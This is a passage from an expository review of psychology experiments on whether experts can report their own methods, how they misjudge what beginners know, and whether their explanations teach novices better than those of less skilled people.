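Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, designed a series of experiments to meet these objections. They studied how people know whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball coming straight towards them. Researchers largely agree that the cue people use is how the angle of their gaze changes as they watch the ball.

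A little mechanics shows why the angle is useful. Suppose the ball starts at eye level, will come back to eye level exactly where the catcher stands, and is in the air for T seconds. If u is its horizontal speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and air resistance is negligible, then after t seconds

height above the eye = ½ g t (T − t)

distance from the catcher = u (T − t)

The tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance. The factor (T − t) cancels, which leaves

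tan α = g t / (2u)

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate until the catch. The angle α also keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It rises even while the ball is falling, because the ball is getting closer quickly enough to make up for the loss of height. The angle eventually falls if the ball is going to land short, and rises faster and faster if the ball is going over the catcher's head. Films of people running to catch balls show that they adjust their speed to keep the angle rising at a decreasing rate, which brings them to the right place at the same time as the ball.

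In the first experiment, 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games imagined catching a ball thrown from 20 metres away and explained how they would know where to go. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he tried to work it out on the spot and got the details wrong. Some of the others credited "experience" but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they looked for the highest point of the flight and ran forward if that point was nearer the thrower. That can't be their method, since a catcher can't see when an approaching ball is at its highest point, and fielders set off in the right direction before the ball gets there.

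Reed and colleagues then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls that landed short, went overhead, or arrived at various heights. Accuracy was as high as 98 per cent for some of these cases, but 28 per cent for a ball caught in front of the eyes, the case that matters most for the strategy. Most said their gaze would go up and then down in that case, and they were just as confident about this answer as about their correct ones. Students who played at university or regional level did no better than those who hardly played.

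In the third experiment, nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, and straight after each throw they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. Video showed that whenever they caught the ball at eye level, the angle of their gaze had risen throughout at a decreasing rate. For the catch closest to eye level, one student chose that description, six said that the angle had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the end. Across the experiments, accuracy was 53 per cent when people chose a description just after a catch and 28 per cent when they answered in their own words, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Shanks and St. John were therefore right that the form of the question matters, but people were still far from fully accurate when they chose from a list.

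These students gave their wrong answers confidently, and those answers came from a reasonable-sounding theory: the ball goes up and comes down, and my eyes follow the ball, so my gaze must go up and come down too. Anyone who ran in a way that made their gaze do this would miss the ball. Reed and colleagues suggest that even the correct answers for other throws came from the same theory, which happens to be right in those cases. If so, the students had no access to the cue at all. Nine people is a small sample, and the difference between "at a decreasing rate" and "then constant" is subtle. But the students who reported a sharp drop had just experienced the opposite.

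### Golfers who cannot remember the putt

In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices to describe the steps in a typical putt, and later to describe everything they could remember about the putt they had just made. The experienced golfers described a typical putt more fully than the novices did, but remembered less about the one they had just made. Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia. Their explanation was that experts do not attend to the steps of an automatic stroke, and so store little about it in memory.

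They tested the explanation by giving some golfers an odd putter with a bent shaft and an unevenly weighted head. The experienced golfers could no longer rely on their usual stroke, and their memories of individual putts became more detailed. So poor memory in general or reluctance to write cannot account for the first result. A follow-up from the same laboratory in 2002 found the same pattern. Both studies measured how much the golfers wrote, not whether it was true. A golfer's long description of a typical putt might come from years of lessons and magazines and poorly match their own stroke.

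In another experiment from that laboratory, experienced golfers putted worse when they had to monitor their swing than when they had to listen for a tone. Polanyi would have expected this, and it fits the view that choking comes from misplaced attention. In *Choking under pressure*, Carr hopes that the research will lead to teaching methods that protect performers from choking.

Describing a skill may also impair later performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, 80 golfers learned a new putt, spent several minutes either describing what they had learned or doing an unrelated task, and then tried the putt again. Flegal and Anderson, in *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), report that among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt found it significantly harder to get back to the required standard, needing roughly twice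 as many attempts. The less skilled golfers showed no such effect. The more skilled golfers were intermediates, not experts, and nobody in the experiment taught anyone, so it did not directly test the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Or why those who teach can't do".

Other results make it doubtful that talking harms skill in general. Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler had people describe a wine and later try to recognise it. Describing the wine made recognition worse for regular drinkers without formal training, but had no significant effect on novices or on trained experts, who have a developed vocabulary for what they taste. The harm may arise when people can perceive finer differences than they can describe. If so, it would mainly affect people of intermediate skill, and learning the right words could prevent it. But in a later study of golf putting, describing the stroke could also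 harm the performance of complete beginners.

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, challenged the idea that expert golfers think little while putting. When golfers were asked to think aloud as they putted, the more skilled ones voiced more thoughts than the less skilled, and the additional thoughts were mostly about planning and analysis. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the stroke, and both said more when the putt was longer or came from a new spot. These findings are compatible with Beilock and Carr's results if practice frees golfers from thinking about the swing and leaves more attention for reading the green, much as the mesh theory proposes. A good golfer might then advise a pupil well on the slope of the green but very poorly on how to move the wrists.

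### Mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the most cited critique of self-knowledge, that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their ordinary choices and judgements. In their view, people explain what they did by consulting a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, so they are right only when the theory happens to be right.

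In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the proportion of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Most of the students still remembered the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide.

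People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same. This similarity is Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence for their theory, because students who had read the description knew no more about its effect than those who were guessing.

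Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. To avoid looking silly, shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice. The word pairs only raised the probability of saying "Tide", so a student who explained that answer by saying their mother used Tide may have been giving the more important cause.

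A later experiment also contradicted one of Nisbett and Wilson's examples. Michael Storms and Nisbett had given people with insomnia a dummy pill and told them it would make them more alert. The participants reported falling asleep 28 per cent faster, supposedly because they could now blame the pill for their restlessness. They insisted they hadn't thought about the pill, which Nisbett and Wilson counted as a failure of self-knowledge. In 1975, Roland Kellogg and Robert Baron repeated the experiment and found the reverse effect. If the pill did not help in the way the theory required, the original participants may have been right that they hadn't thought about it.

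Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that no experimental programme had continued the work despite its fame. To continue it, they asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. So a fluent and specific explanation does not prove that a person remembers how they made a decision. However, the faces were unfamiliar and the choice had no consequences, so the experiment is a poor model of a doctor's diagnosis.

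### When thinking aloud is accurate

Ericsson and Simon replied that psychologists had failed to distinguish between very different ways of asking. Their theory is that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, and some of what they attended to recently. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head attends to several intermediate results, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can say them aloud as they come up. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer without any intermediate steps, so if a psychologist asks how they did it, they will have to invent a step or say that they just knew.

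The theory separates thinking aloud from explaining. People who think aloud say what is already in mind, putting images into words where necessary. This may slow them down but shouldn't change the course of their thinking. People who have to give reasons or describe movements must look for information they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change what they do. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this distinction in 2011 by pooling 94 studies. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while having to explain tended to improve it. On this account, Flegal and Anderson's golfers were doing something quite different from thinking aloud, because they had to describe their movements afterwards.

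When researchers ask people about a specific thought as they have it or soon after, the answers can be very accurate. One study seemed to show that people sorted cards in ways that contradicted the rules they stated. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated it and found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The original contradiction came from lucky guesses and from rules that were ambiguous for the pictures on the cards. In another experiment, participants gave a reason that fitted their choice on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

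Ericsson and Simon attributed Nisbett and Wilson's results to how the questions were asked. Interviewers often asked some time after the event, when the relevant thoughts had faded. They also asked people why they had taken more electric shocks than average. Nobody could answer this from memory, because they hadn't been comparing themselves with other people. Asking "why" led people to offer theories about their behavior instead.

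Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Ericsson and Simon both used a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Most then quickly tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people lacked access to their own thought processes. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the people who didn't mention the hint were those who had found the solution in a single step, while everyone who described several steps did mention it. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint, which is hard to explain by forgetting alone.

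The two sides agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can report little about how they recognize things, retrieve memories or control their movements. This is a large concession about expertise, because fast recognition is much of what distinguishes an expert.

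*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can know how they choose. In the main experiments, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features such as size or the quality of the plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues also estimated the weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 per participant in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at working out the weights. The participants seem to have known something that an observer could not infer from their behaviour.

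Older studies assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. Only 40 per cent of these participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts such as going by a single feature. A researcher who fits the wrong model will mark some correct reports as wrong. Participants were less accurate about which shortcut they had used, though better than chance. The experiment also made reporting easy because it listed every feature on the screen, whereas an experienced doctor has to pick the features out of a patient's appearance and history. Experts in several fields misreport how much weight they give to each feature.

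### Which skills people can report

The evidence that skilled people lose access to their own methods is strongest where fast perception guides movement. Catchers could not recognise the cue they had just used, even with the right answer in front of them. The better players were no more accurate, though in the third experiment they were more confident. Only two of the nine participants in that experiment counted as skilled. For slow, deliberate work, the evidence favours Ericsson and Simon. People who calculate, test hypotheses or compare listed options can usually say what they are considering if asked about a particular case while it is fresh. Recognition in chess or diagnosis falls in between, because the expert can report the conclusion and any reasoning that follows, but often not the cue that prompted the recognition.

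It is less certain that experts once had the knowledge and lost it through practice. People reported less after Dean and Martin's extra trials, and Beilock and Carr's golfers remembered fewer details of a stroke that had become routine. But children learn to catch without anyone telling them about the angle of gaze, and many typists may never have memorised the keyboard. An instructor who has forgotten a step might recover it by doing the task with unfamiliar equipment, as the golfers did with the odd putter, while a cue that the instructor never noticed has to be found by measurement.

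The experienced golfers could say more than novices about putting in general, and more came to mind as they planned a putt, so people's access to their own methods does not simply shrink as they gain skill. Most occupations combine these kinds of skill, so an expert is likely to report some parts of the work well and others badly. A surgeon, for example, may explain the plan of an operation clearly but leave out many of the decisions they made while carrying it out.

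## Experiments on how well experts judge what beginners know

An instructor who can describe every step of a method still has to guess what a learner already knows in order to decide which steps the learner needs to hear. People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will understand, which researchers call the curse of knowledge.

### Traders who knew the answer

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested economists' usual assumption that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person would think. They gave 51 business students, the forecasters, reports written in January 1980 on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for that year. Two months later, two groups of nine other business students, the traders, read the same reports along with the true 1980 earnings.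 They then traded assets that paid the forecasters' average prediction. The true earnings didn't affect the payout, so the traders did best to ignore them.

The traders also guessed the forecasters' average directly. Camerer and colleagues described these guesses with a simple model:

guess = w × true earnings + (1 − w) × forecasters' average

Suppose the forecasters predicted $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. A trader who ignores the true figure guesses $3.00 (w = 0), and one who thinks anybody could have foreseen the result guesses $4.00 (w = 1). A guess of $3.40 gives w = 0.4. The traders' guesses and the market prices generally fell between the two extremes. Other students, who were asked to make the same guesses without seeing the true earnings, showed no such bias, so the extra knowledge caused it.

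Knowing the result can also change which evidence seems important. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, mentioned that an acquisition had temporarily cut its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share. In 1980, earnings rose by about 30 cents. Camerer and colleagues point out that this detail stands out to a reader who knows about the rise, while a forecaster might have passed over it. A teacher who already knows the solution to a problem may likewise think the key clue is obvious.

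None of these traders was an expert on the companies. They knew only one number that the forecasters didn't, and they had learned it a few minutes earlier. The curse of knowledge therefore doesn't require years of practice, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that much practice makes it worse.

### Songs that only the tapper can hear

The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral dissertation in psychology at Stanford. Newton asked some people to choose a song from a list of 25 famous ones, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners recognised three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5 per cent.

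Tappers can hardly help hearing the tune in their heads as they knock, while the listener hears only knocks, without pitch or words. The gap between 50 and 2.5 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The study is famous, thanks in large part to Chip and Dan Heath's book *Made to Stick*, but it is a single dissertation, and its task removes almost everything that makes a song recognisable. A lecturer has words, diagrams and the students' questions to work with, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how badly lecturers misjudge their students.

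Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly studied something closer to ordinary speech by having speakers say ambiguous sentences to listeners and try to convey one particular meaning. University of Chicago's *All research*, a summary of work in this area, gives the example "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle". Speakers who mean that the man is on the bicycle "hear" a clear pause after "woman", but listeners don't. Most speakers overestimated how well listeners understood them, and later work found that the error was larger between close friends.

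Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the speakers and knew the intended meaning. The Chicago Maroon reported that these overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had done. This result is hard to reconcile with the trading experiment, in which knowledge alone biased people who weren't trying to communicate anything. The difference may be that overhearers could notice that a sentence sounded ambiguous, while traders had nothing comparable to check. If the finding extends to teaching, a colleague listening to a lecture might judge its clarity better than the lecturer does, even if both know the subject equally well.

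### How long will a beginner take?

Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999) compared how well experts, intermediates and beginners predicted the time novices would need for a task on a mobile phone, which was still unfamiliar to many people. OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, describes the task as learning to do things like save and erase a voicemail message with the help of detailed instructions. The experts underestimated the time by more than the intermediates did.

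People who become experts might be fast learners who expect others to be fast too. Hinds addressed this possibility in a second study by experimentally varying how much expertise people had. Again, those with more expertise made worse predictions.

Hinds also tried two ways of making the experts' predictions more accurate. In one, the experts recalled their own first attempts before making an estimate. In the other, they received a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. Neither improved their accuracy. Thinking back can't help much if the memory has faded, and a list of problems doesn't include how long each one will delay a beginner.

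OpenSesame adds that when Hinds asked people to break the task into steps, the experts named as many steps as the beginners did. If this second-hand account is right, the experts could still recall and describe the procedure, but they misjudged how hard each step would be for someone else.

Hinds measured experts' predictions of how long beginners would take, not their teaching. In later work with Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer, Hinds measured what learners achieve under more and less skilled instructors. An expert who expects a lesson to take ten minutes may slow down when a learner looks confused, but people who write manuals and online courses can't see their readers and must rely on their predictions.

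### Why equations look easy to people who know algebra

The same algebra problem can be written as an equation, in words or as a story. The equation 4x + 3 = 11 becomes, in words, "some number multiplied by 4, plus 3, makes 11". As a story, someone pays £11 for four notebooks and a £3 pen and wants to know the price of a notebook. Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger asked teachers to rank problems of these kinds by how hard pupils would find them. Of 67 high school mathematics teachers, 76 per cent predicted that the equations would be easiest. In tests with matched problems, pupils who were learning algebra found the equations hardest. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) report that most of the 35 mathematics education researchers they surveyed also expected stories to be harder than equations.

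A mathematician sees the equation as the story problem with the notebooks and the pen removed. Solving the story then seems to take two steps, writing the equation and solving it, so the teachers reasoned that the story can't be easier than the equation alone. But many pupils never write the equation. They take £3 from £11 and divide the remaining £8 by four to get £2, or they guess a price and check whether it works. *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) examined pupils' strategies and found that pupils reasoned differently from what most of the teachers and researchers expected.

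Solving the equation also requires knowledge that the teacher uses without noticing. A pupil has to know that 4x means "4 times x", that the multiplication comes before the addition, and that whatever happens to one side must happen to the other. Someone who has studied university mathematics applies these rules automatically, so the notation looks simple to them.

Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, studied 48 people preparing to teach in secondary schools. Those with more advanced mathematical training were more likely to believe, mistakenly, that pupils must master equations before they can solve word and story problems, whichever programme they were in and whatever they planned to teach. Nathan and Petrosino use the term "expert blind spot" for the tendency of teachers with advanced knowledge to organise lessons around the principles and notation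 of the discipline instead of around how beginners learn it.

*An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* describes a larger survey of 105 teachers that supports the same conclusion. High school teachers, who have extensive training in mathematics, made the poorest predictions, and middle school teachers made the best.

But training isn't the only possible cause. *The Symbol Precedence View of Mathematical Development* (Nathan, Long and Alibali, 2002) examined ten widely used textbooks and found that they put symbolic problems before verbal ones. Teachers may have absorbed this order from the books, and those who studied the most mathematics have probably spent the most time with such books. Middle school teachers may also predict better because they see more pupils at the stage in question and so have more pedagogical content knowledge (knowledge of how pupils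 learn a subject, including their typical errors). The teachers weren't randomly assigned to study more or less mathematics, so the surveys can't separate these explanations.

The teachers' belief is partly true. In 2008 Koedinger, Martha Alibali and Nathan found that equations are easier than stories on more complicated problems, where informal methods become unwieldy. Problems that would challenge a teacher are mostly of this kind. The teachers may have learned from their own experience that equations are easier, and wrongly assumed the same was true for their pupils.

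### Experts' confidence in their own explanations

People who misjudge what a learner knows may also misjudge how well they can explain it. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics. The participants then wrote full explanations and rated their understanding again, and a lower second rating meant they had been overconfident.

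Expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, but when they wrote the explanation, they were surprised by how little they understood. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics they knew only from everyday familiarity, but were overconfident about topics from the subject they had studied at college. Fisher and Keil attributed this overconfidence to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten since studying the subject.

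A graduate remembers having understood the subject and mistakes this for understanding it now. Many graduates stop using their college subject, however, so the finding may not apply to a chemist who works with the material every day. Fisher and Keil's participants had lost details they could once put into words, whereas the players in the catching experiments had never noticed the cue they used. Someone who has forgotten such details can discover the gap by writing out the explanation before the lesson, which is much better than discovering it in front of a class.

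### Perspective, fluency or forgetting

Psychologists have explained the curse of knowledge in several ways. Many describe it as a failure of perspective-taking, in which people start from what they know and don't adjust enough for the other person's ignorance. Others attribute it to fluency, where people think a question is easy for everybody because the answer comes to them quickly. Forgetting is another possible explanation, since people who no longer remember learning something can't use the memory to judge how hard it was.

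Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, argue for a further explanation, that people lack good information about what others know. In their first experiment, 131 students went through 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they answered the questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying it. By the last round, their own scores had risen from 43 to 88 per cent. Their average estimate for other students had risen from 53 to 57 per cent, when the true figure was 44. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

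Most of the overestimate was already there in the first round, when the students had seen each answer only once. Further learning added a little. In a second experiment, students saw the answers to only half of the questions, and their overestimates grew only for that half. Seeing the answers also helped students judge which questions were harder. For example, if the answer is an obscure name, few people will probably know it.

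As students learned more, they relied less on their own success as a guide to everyone else's. If failed perspective-taking were the main problem, this reliance should not have dropped. Tullis and Feder tried to reduce it further in their last experiment, in which 352 students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. Half answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The rest made all their estimates first. Those who estimated first relied less on their own knowledge but were no better at telling hard questions from easy ones (the correlations were 0.47 for them and 0.48 for the others). Tullis and Feder conclude that the students had nothing better to use in place of their own experience.

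The results of this experiment are more compatible with the perspective-taking explanation than that conclusion suggests. Students who answered first gave their own experience a weight of 0.55, and those who didn't gave it 0.48, but a weight of about 0.35 would have matched how informative that experience was. Both groups relied on it too heavily, so a larger reduction might have improved their estimates.

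Trivia answers learned within the hour are also unusually easy to discount, because people know exactly where they got them. Tullis and Feder accept that this is harder outside the laboratory, where people have to work out which parts of their knowledge are unusual. An engineer who learned to read circuit diagrams thirty years ago may no longer think of it as something people have to learn. Such forgetting could make an error that is small in the laboratory large at work, and it would also explain why Hinds's experts gained nothing from thinking back.

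### Telling the expert about the learner

General appeals to judge other people's knowledge more accurately have rarely worked. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which people remained biased after explicit warnings about the curse of knowledge or instructions to consider the other person's view. Financial rewards for ignoring private knowledge didn't reduce the bias in accounting decisions either.

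Camerer and colleagues tested whether money and feedback would reduce the bias. Students working alone earned a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent of the forecasters' average. Thirteen of them also learned the correct average after every guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who didn't. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half, apparently in part because the less biased traders were somewhat more active and so influenced the prices everyone saw.

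This is weak evidence against feedback in general. The groups were small and there were only eight companies, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. More importantly, learning that the forecasters expected $3.00 from one company is little help in guessing what they expected from the next. A teacher who marks thirty answers to the same algebra problem gets far more useful information, because next year's pupils will probably make many of the same mistakes.

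Working directly with a learner does not guarantee that a tutor knows what the learner understands. In 2004 Michelene Chi and colleagues studied how well one-to-one tutors could judge their pupils' understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a paper on explaining computer systems' decisions, cites the study as showing that novice tutors' assessments were "profoundly inaccurate". A pupil may nod while following a different idea from the tutor's, which gives the tutor no reason to ask.

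Matthias Nückles, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl got better results in 2005 by giving experts the missing information directly. In their experiment, 80 pairs of people exchanged written questions and answers, as on a computer helpdesk. Experts who saw information about how much the person asking knew gave advice that was more effective and took less effort to get across. The information allowed them to adjust an answer to the particular person, for example by explaining a technical term only to someone who didn't know it, rather than just reminding them to write simply for everybody. Hinds's list of common problems had described beginners in general, and her experts made no use of it. Getting this information is harder for a teacher, who has to find out what each of thirty pupils doesn't know, than for a helpdesk, which can ask each caller a few questions.

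## Experiments comparing learners taught by experts and by less skilled people

Experts who misjudge what beginners know may still teach them more than less skilled people would. The main experiments comparing the two kinds of teacher produced conflicting results, mostly because they gave learners different final tasks.

### Advice from good and bad players of a word game

In the largest project, reported in *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) studied 8,693 adults to find out whether the people who perform best at a game also give the best advice about it. In their main game, Word Scramble, players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can on a four-by-four board of letters. Any English word of three or more letters counts unless it is a proper noun. The letters of a word must be next to one another on the board, and no square can be used twice in the same word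 (Young, 2022, *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*).

The researchers first tested whether people prefer advice from top performers. More than 1,100 people played three rounds, learned that 100 earlier players had written advice, and said whose advice they would like to read. Most wanted advice from the best players, regardless of how the researchers worded the question.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, the team then tested the advice. They had 100 advisers play six rounds, write advice for future players and rate its quality. (A summary by the training company Humintell, *[STUDY] Do the Best Performers Give the Best Advice?* (2022), puts the number of advisers at 78.) Some advisers, for example, recommended looking for short words, and others for certain parts of words. The best players thought they had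 written the best advice.

Another 2,085 people then played six rounds. After the first round, a randomly selected group each read advice from one randomly chosen adviser, and the rest got no advice. Players did better after reading advice, but on average the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. Levari and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with darts, which depends on movement instead of vocabulary.

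Random assignment rules out the possibility that the keenest learners ended up with the best players' advice. But the result is less precise than the number of learners suggests. The comparison between good and bad players depends on the number of advisers, and with about a hundred, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the best players' advice.

The learners thought that the top performers' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. Another 300 people, who judged the advice without using it, also preferred the top performers' advice. To find out why, the researchers had two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study code each piece of advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate, obvious and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted both how helpful people found the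 advice and how much they believed it had improved their play. It did not correlate with how much they actually improved. The best players had written more suggestions, and Levari and colleagues conclude that people mistook quantity for quality. A firm that asks trainees which instructor helped them most could easily make the same mistake.

Levari and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the advice was no better, though the experiment doesn't show which of them apply. Top performers may no longer think consciously about the fundamentals and so leave them out, as a baseball player who has batted since childhood may not think to mention grip. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of access. Top performers may also be poor at putting what they know into words. Or they may have given more good suggestions than a learner could follow at once, which is a failure of fit to the learner.

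It may also be that a high score at Word Scramble depends mostly on a large vocabulary and a quick eye, which tips can't teach. If there are only a few useful tips, and average players can think of them as easily as the best players can, the best players had little extra to teach.

The "top performers" played for only six minutes in the experiment, so they may have been quite new to the game, and none had to meet the definition of an expert. The learners had only five minutes to use the advice they had read. Young points out that with more time, they might have benefited from the longer advice. She adds that the experiments concern advice on how to do something, and that a successful investor who can't teach investing may still have useful tips on what to buy. Levari and colleagues also say that an adviser's performance may be a useful guide in other situations. Within these limits, the result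 fits Ryle's view that giving advice takes techniques of its own.

### Wiring one circuit, then another

Pamela Hinds, whose mobile phone experiments showed that experts underestimated how long novices would take, later studied what novices learn from experts. In *Bothered by abstraction* (2001), Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. According to zenlex's blog post about the paper, *Expertise* (2022), the beginners had no background in electronics before they learned the task, and both groups recorded their instructions on video.

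The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners and fewer concrete ones. For example, a beginner might say "put the end of the red wire in the third hole", while an expert might say "connect the switch in series with the lamp". A novice can follow the beginner's instruction without knowing what a series connection is, but that instruction is useless for a circuit with a different layout. The expert's instruction applies to any circuit with a switch and a lamp, but the novice has to work out what it means.

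In an experiment by Hinds and colleagues, novices who followed a beginner's instructions wired a circuit better than those who followed an expert's, and reported fewer problems with the instructions. But the novices who had learned from experts did better on a different task in the same field. The researchers suggest that the abstract concepts in the experts' instructions helped these novices transfer what they had learned.

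Learners taught by beginners did better on the original circuit, but those taught by experts did better on the new task. Both tasks measure learning, so a study that used only one of them would have reached a conclusion about who teaches better that depended on which task it chose.

According to zenlex, half of the novices repeated the original task in the second round instead of getting a new one, and those who had learned from experts improved more. They may not have overtaken the others, because they had done worse the first time and had more room to improve. Abstract instructions may also take longer to become useful, because a novice who has wired one circuit can relate the concepts to that experience.

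The idea that abstraction explains the result is still an inference, because experts and beginners differ in many ways besides how abstractly they talk, and any of these might have helped with the new task. German researchers later used explanations of a disease to try to find out which difference matters.

### Cardiologists and medical students explain a heart infection

The explanations came from *A Graph-Oriented Approach to Measuring Expertise* (Lachner, Gurlitt and Nückles, 2012), in which six cardiologists, averaging 19.5 years of experience, and six advanced medical students read about a fictitious patient with bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart that often damages the valves. They then explained the patient's symptoms and test results in writing. All 12 made the correct diagnosis, so the students were intermediates who already knew a good deal about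 the disease.

The researchers turned each explanation into a diagram, with a point for every concept and a line for every relation the writer stated between two concepts. They then counted the fragments, which are groups of concepts with no line to the rest of the diagram. Fewer fragments meant a more coherent explanation. For example, if someone writes that bacteria settle on a valve, that they damage it, and that blood leaks back through the damaged valve, those statements form one fragment. If the writer also mentions a fever but doesn't connect it with the bacteria, the fever belongs to a second fragment.

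They also counted what the writers left out. They drew up a reference model containing the causal steps that a reader needs in order to understand the disease. If R is the set of concepts in the model and P the set in a writer's explanation, then

omissions = the number of concepts in R that are not in P

On average, the cardiologists omitted 4 concepts and the students omitted 2, but the cardiologists' explanations had 3.5 fragments and the students' had 6.5. So the experts left out more steps, as one would expect if practice had merged those steps, but they connected the remaining ones more thoroughly.

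Lachner and Nückles (2013), in *Experts’ Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, then tested what novices learn from such explanations. They recruited 68 medicine and biology students, most of them early in their degree, who had taken no cardiology courses. Each student received one of four explanations at random, two by cardiologists and two by fifth-year medical students, and had 25 minutes to study it along with the description of the patient. Afterwards the students answered nine multiple-choice questions about facts and wrote answers to two harder questions, on why endocarditis can lead to cardiogenic shock (when the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood) and whether it can cause a stroke. To answer the stroke question, a student might reason that material from an infected valve can break off, travel to the brain and block an artery.

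| Average score out of 9 | Read a cardiologist's explanation | Read a medical student's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, before reading | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Facts, after reading | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Transfer to new questions | 5.44 | 3.63 |

The groups differed in transfer by about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment on teaching. The difference in factual knowledge was not statistically reliable. Both groups gained only about one point on the factual test, so it had little chance of showing which explanations were better. Lachner and Nückles attribute the small gains to the shortness of the explanations, which averaged 157 words.

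The students thought aloud as they read. Those given a medical student's explanation restated the text in 51 per cent of their remarks, compared with 33 per cent for those given a cardiologist's. The cardiologists' readers connected the text with something they already knew in 20 per cent of their remarks, compared with 11 per cent for the other group. Their complaints of not understanding were not reliably more frequent than the other group's. Students who made more connections, either to their own knowledge or between parts of the text, also tended to do better on the transfer questions, but the correlation was only 0.30, so these connections explain a small part of the differences in performance.

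### Coherence and missing detail

In a companion study with other novices, Lachner and Nückles asked which feature of the cardiologists' explanations had helped. Again, novices who read these explanations did better on transfer and about equally well on facts. The number of omitted details had no effect on transfer, while coherence accounted for much of the experts' advantage. In the lecture *Erklären als Kernkompetenz von Lehrenden* ("Explaining as a core skill of teachers"), Nückles (2018) reports that reading an expert's explanation raised transfer by 0.34 on a standardised scale. When the researchers allowed for coherence, the effect dropped to 0.18 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Allowing instead for how abstract the explanations were did not reduce the effect at all.

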